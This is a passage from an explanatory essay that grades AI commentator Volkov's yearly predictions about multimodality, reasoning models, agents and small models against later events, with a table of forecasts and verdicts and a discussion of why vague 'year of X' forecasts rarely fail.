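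The method works. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, training on R1's solutions raised an older DeepSeek model's score on MATH-500 from 74.6% to 83.2%. R1 is DeepSeek's own model, so this test doesn't show whether the company copied from American ones. DeepSeek also distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen models. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on AIME, close to R1's 79.8%, but the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 28.9%.

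Distillation doesn't take much data either. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho estimated that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who follows open models closely, thought that this much could meaningfully improve a model's later training. But he also pointed out that a strong reasoning model normally needs large-scale reinforcement learning. A lab that copies answers still has to build the systems for that and pay for the computing.

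In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Ho guessed that distillation lets a lab get close to the leaders' general abilities with several times less computing, which would make up for much, but not all, of a tenfold gap. He called the evidence patchy. Some of it comes from narrow tests where distilled models look better than they are in general use.

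The Chinese labs have also made advances of their own, including the way V3 compresses what it stores about earlier text. Ho doubted that these could close the rest of the gap, because American companies can read the papers and use the same ideas with more chips. His account fits the record since 2023 better than the view that Chinese labs merely copy American ones or the view that they are about to overtake them. If he is right, the closed labs also have some control over the lag, since rivals can't train on the answers of an unreleased model.

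## What did he predict, and what came true?

Most of Volkov's forecasts came true, but he worded them so loosely that they could hardly have failed. He usually predicted that the coming year would be "the year of" something already well under way. He was right about reasoning models in 2025 and partly right about agents, which became popular among programmers but less so elsewhere. His one forecast that went against the trend, about small models in 2026, has done badly.

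| Date | Who | Forecast | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 December 2023 | Volkov | 2024 will be the year of multimodality | Right that it would spread, but reasoning models mattered more |
| 1 March 2024 | Volkov, as his interviewer summed him up | Agents are not there yet but are getting better | Right |
| 2 January 2025 | Volkov | 2025 "looks like" agents and reasoning | Right on reasoning, half right on agents |
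| 9 January 2025 | LDJ | More papers will show reasoning habits that nobody trained in | Right within two weeks |
| 8 January 2026 | Volkov | Small models with clever software around them will beat raw scale | Mostly wrong so far |
| 15 January 2026 | Volkov | Long-running groups of agents are a preview of how teams will ship software in 2026 | Looks right |

The table would be much longer if it included the panel's predictions for 2024, but they are hard to find. Volkov listed them at the end of ThursdAI's 28 December 2023 newsletter, and podcast directories cut the text off before the list. Only his own forecast, which appears earlier in the newsletter, can be graded.

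### 2024, the year of multimodality

Volkov wrote that there was "no doubt" about this prediction, but he didn't explain what would count as success. At a minimum, multimodal models had to become normal during 2024, and on a stricter reading they had to matter at least as much as anything else that year.

They did become normal. In May OpenAI released GPT-4o, a single model for text, images and sound. Voice assistants had usually used one program to transcribe speech, a language model to write a reply and another program to read it aloud. Each step adds delay, and the transcript loses the speaker's tone. In December Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, which could hold a spoken conversation about live video. By the end of the year Willison, in *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, considered image input common and thought audio and video were starting to emerge.

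Open models also improved. In the week of his forecast, Volkov was excited about Apple's Ferret, which could answer a question about a circled part of a picture and give the coordinates of what it found. A year later he was trying out QvQ, an open model from Alibaba's Qwen team that reasons step by step about an image. Two weeks after that, the developer of Moondream, a vision model small enough to run on cheap devices, came on the show with a version that could detect where a person in a photo was looking.

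Other commentators thought the forecast had come true even on the stricter reading. The newsletter AI with Allie (2024) said that "multimodality was everything" that year. Learn Prompting's *The Multimodal AI Boom* (2024) called predictions like Volkov's "spot on", but it came out on 11 December, nine days before OpenAI announced o3.

Reasoning models turned out to be the more important development, although OpenAI had released the first o1 preview only in September. They changed how nearly every major lab trained its models the following year. They had also impressed Volkov more by the end of 2024, when o3 left him "shaken".

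The forecast was also safe, because Volkov was predicting that two of the biggest AI companies would continue what they had started. OpenAI already had a version of GPT-4 that could read images, and he compared Ferret with it in the same newsletter. Google had announced Gemini as a multimodal model earlier that month.

He was more cautious about agents, unlike many people in the business at the time. In *AI Agents in 2024*, Tizkova, whose employer E2B sells cloud computing for agents, collected forecasts from founders and developers and was pleased that they saw 2024 as "the year of AI agents". Demetrios Brinkmann interviewed Volkov in MLOps Community's *Becoming an AI Evangelist* (2024) and summed up Volkov's view as "still not there yet, but they're getting better". Brinkmann thought autonomous agents were nonsense and had expected a sales pitch. Volkov's caution was justified, since Willison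 concluded at the end of 2024 that agents "still haven't really happened yet".

### 2025, agents and reasoning

Volkov gave his forecast for 2025 at the end of ThursdAI's *is 25' the year of AI agents?* (2025), the notes to his interview with João Moura of CrewAI: "it looks like 2025 is agents and reasoning". CrewAI's software lets a company set up "crews", groups of agents that divide a job among themselves.

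His reason was that all of the week's news had been about those two subjects. This is weak evidence, because it was a holiday week with very little news. His list included Hugging Face's toolkit for building agents, a medical reasoning model and a small reasoning model with 3 billion parameters.

The interview gave him better reasons. Moura told him that large companies were adopting agents, starting with internal jobs. CrewAI had 13 crews running around the clock, on work such as preparing for meetings and taking phone calls. Stripe had also released a way for agents to make payments, and Okta had released a way to manage what they could log in to. Moura sells agent software, so his account of demand is probably optimistic, but Stripe and Okta had less reason to build for a market they didn't expect to exist.

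Volkov included his doubts in the same notes, recalling that AutoGPT "did not work". It took a goal from the user and called GPT-4 in a loop, letting the model choose each next step. Errors compound in this design. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time and never corrects its mistakes will complete a 20-step job only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it will complete the job 82% of the time. A fairly small improvement in the model can therefore make a useless agent useful, and so can a way of catching mistakes. Volkov had tried the second approach in 2023 with a trick he called "TrAI/Catch". When his code hit an error, he sent the error message back to the model and asked for a correction.

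CrewAI's users relied on similar checks. Volkov noted down one that tests whether every link in an agent's answer leads to a working page. Crews also keep several kinds of memory, including short-term memory for the current run, long-term memory that lasts across runs, and memory for entities such as company names.

He also doubted whether reasoning models suited agents at all. CrewAI's customers had mostly used GPT-4o mini in 2024 because it was fast and cheap. Reasoning models like o1 had not had much success in agents. They were slow, and people had to write instructions for them differently. Someone reading the notes in January could reasonably have concluded that agents in 2025 would not use reasoning models.

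A week later, Volkov widened the forecast to "emergent reasoning" while discussing rStar-Math, a Microsoft project with small maths models. Its developers reported that the models had begun to reflect on their own mistakes without being trained to. LDJ predicted more papers with findings like this, and DeepSeek published one on 20 January, about R1. The company had trained one version with reinforcement learning alone, and that version learned to re-examine its own solutions. LDJ's prediction came true faster than any other on the list and is one of the more specific.

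### Did it come true?

The reasoning half of the prediction came true. Raschka headed the first part of his review of 2025 "The Year of Reasoning, RLVR, and GRPO" (RLVR and GRPO are training methods), and Willison began his with "The year of 'reasoning'". Developers also removed the obstacle Moura had described. By December, reasoning models could use tools in the middle of a chain of thought, and OpenAI was building models like GPT-5.2 largely for agents.

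The verdict on agents in the 2025 review, "it came true", needs more checking. In that passage, which Claude drafted, Volkov offers five pieces of evidence:

- Claude Code, which runs in a programmer's command line
- MCP, a shared standard for connecting models to outside tools and data
- apps that run inside ChatGPT
- Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with an agent built in
- AgentKit, OpenAI's tools for building agents

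All five are products or standards. They show that companies spent the year building agents and what agents need. But a launch is poor evidence that something works, as Volkov had seen with AutoGPT.

The list omits OpenAI's Operator, the big agent launch of January 2025, although it appears further down in the review. Operator used a web browser to book and order things for people. By OpenAI's own figures at launch, the model behind it completed 38% of the tasks on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer use on which people managed 72%. In July the company merged Operator into a broader ChatGPT agent.

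The evidence for coding agents is much better. In ThursdAI's *Agent Skills Deep Dive, GPT 5.2 Codex Builds a Browser* (2026), Volkov said that Claude Code was reportedly already a billion-dollar business. He also said that Anthropic had built Cowork, a version for people who don't program, in a week and a half, and that Claude Code had written all of it. In IBM's podcast episode *AI year in review* (2025), panellist Chris Hay argued that Claude Code and ChatGPT's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, were the "super agents" that people had hoped for.

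Outside coding and research, the year looked less impressive. Platformer's *11 predictions for 2026* (2025) made the modest claim that 2025 brought the first consumer agents. AI with Allie's *The Entire 2025 AI Year in Review* cited a McKinsey survey in which 23% of respondents said their companies were scaling up an agent system and another 39% said theirs had only begun. The true share with a working agent was probably lower, because respondents were describing their own companies and people disagree about what an agent is. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, was blunter in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, writing that "despite all the hype, agents didn't turn out to be reliable".

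Marcus and the programmers can both be right. A coding agent can run the program it has just written, read the error message and try again, which automates Volkov's old trick. If it still fails, the programmer discards the attempt and loses a few minutes. An agent that books the wrong flight gets no error message, and its user may not get the money back. METR's standard of success half the time therefore suits coding much better than booking flights.

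The agents forecast was right about programming but premature about most other work. Volkov's episode titles since then suggest that the trend continued. One from July 2026 includes "Codex hits 9M", presumably a count of users of OpenAI's coding agent, and another from October is "Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's R&D".

### What he expected from 2026

Volkov opened 2026 without a list of predictions. There was no live show on 1 January, and in the notes he only wished his readers an "eventful and crazy 2026". The six themes at the top of the 2025 review all concern past events.

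A week later, on 8 January, Volkov made a real forecast. He wrote in ThursdAI that it felt like the year when smaller models with clever harnesses would "outperform raw scale". A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its memory and decides when to call it. His example was MiroThinker 1.5, an open model with 30 billion parameters that makes a guess, searches for evidence and then revises it. It had beaten models with a trillion parameters on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web.

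This forecast is more interesting than the others because most of the industry was betting on bigger models, but it has not held up well. Volkov's titles from July 2026 mention open models with 975 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters, and one from October mentions an 816-billion-parameter model from Meta. The larger of the July models, Kimi K3, also came closest to the leading closed models. Small models did improve, and one July title mentions a 27-billion-parameter model running on a phone, but they have not overtaken the large ones.

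Volkov was right that harnesses would matter, as Cloutier and colleagues' preference for Claude Fable 5 over K3 suggests. But he wrongly expected good harnesses to favour small models, because the makers of large models could build them too.

On 15 January, Volkov described an experiment in which Cursor, which makes a code editor, let GPT-5.2 work for a week on building a web browser from scratch. Hundreds of agents ran at once, some planning and others carrying out the plans, and they produced millions of lines of code. Volkov called it "a preview of how teams will ship in 2026". The growth of coding agents since then fits this prediction, although he didn't say how many teams he meant.

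### Why "the year of X" is hard to get wrong

A forecast of this kind has a deadline but no threshold for success. The forecaster can claim to be right if agents are at all more common in December than in January, which is true of almost everything in a growing field.

A year can also be "the year of" several things at once. The 2025 review has six themes, including Chinese open models, realistic generated video and the size of investments. Anyone who had predicted one of the six in January could have claimed in December that it came true. The sixth theme came from Volkov's co-host Ryan Carson, who had suggested calling 2025 "The Year of Google's Comeback" a week before the review. Willison's review of 2024 has a section headed "The year of slop", meaning AI-generated junk text and images, and he had a good case for that label too.

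Many other people made the same predictions as Volkov. *our ai predictions for 2025*, from the podcast AI for Humans, included "2025 = The Year of the Agent" and the prediction that agents would "be everywhere". Tizkova's developers had already called 2024 the year of the agent. In January 2026 the newsletter AI Weekly Wrap-Up presented agents as the new paradigm for the year ahead, after what it called mostly disappointing results from AI projects in large companies. Someone will eventually be right if people make this prediction every year, but Volkov deserves some credit for waiting until 2025.

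A more exact forecast could have been right or wrong, depending on what it specified. He would apparently have been right if he had predicted that an agent would become a billion-dollar business by the end of 2025, but he would have been wrong if he had predicted that most companies would be scaling up agents, since the McKinsey figure was 23%.

Some industry leaders made stronger predictions that failed. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) notes that Altman had expected fully autonomous AIs to enter the workforce in 2025. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had expected AI to be writing 90% of all code by the end of the year. Neither had happened by mid-January 2026. Altman's forecast was close in substance to Volkov's, but it failed while Volkov's "came true" mainly because Altman's was more specific.

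Specific predictions can also come true. In *Nine Big Predictions for AI in 2024*, Jeffries forecast that an open model would equal or surpass GPT-4 on most major benchmarks that year. He named the rival, the kind of test and a threshold, "most". The forecast still left some room for argument, because OpenAI sold several versions of GPT-4 and he didn't list the benchmarks in the forecast itself. But DeepSeek's V3 beat even GPT-4o on most of the tests its developers ran, so he was right at least five days before the year ended. *AI predictions for 2025* (2025) gave a similar forecast an "A" because of Meta's Llama 3.

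Jeffries was less careful with his forecast that hackers would steal from AI companies. He called it the surest of his nine predictions, then added that if it didn't happen in 2024, it was certain to happen within five years. He also pointed out that such hackers don't advertise their successes, which made the forecast almost impossible to prove wrong.

Forecasters who grade their own predictions can be generous even when they are sincere. Marcus gave himself 16 out of 17 for 2025, and terms like "reliable" leave a lot of room for judgment. Willison was harsher on himself, admitting in *Oxide and Friends Predictions 2026, today at 4pm PT* (Willison, 2026) that "with hindsight I did very badly" on the predictions he had made on a podcast a year earlier.

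The investment firm Radical Ventures (2025) published ten predictions for 2025 and reviewed them at the end of the year. The first, which anyone could check, was that Meta would start charging for its Llama models. The firm marked it "Wrong" and explained that Llama 4 had been a disappointment, Chinese open models had overtaken it, and Mark Zuckerberg had reorganised Meta's AI work instead of charging for Llama.
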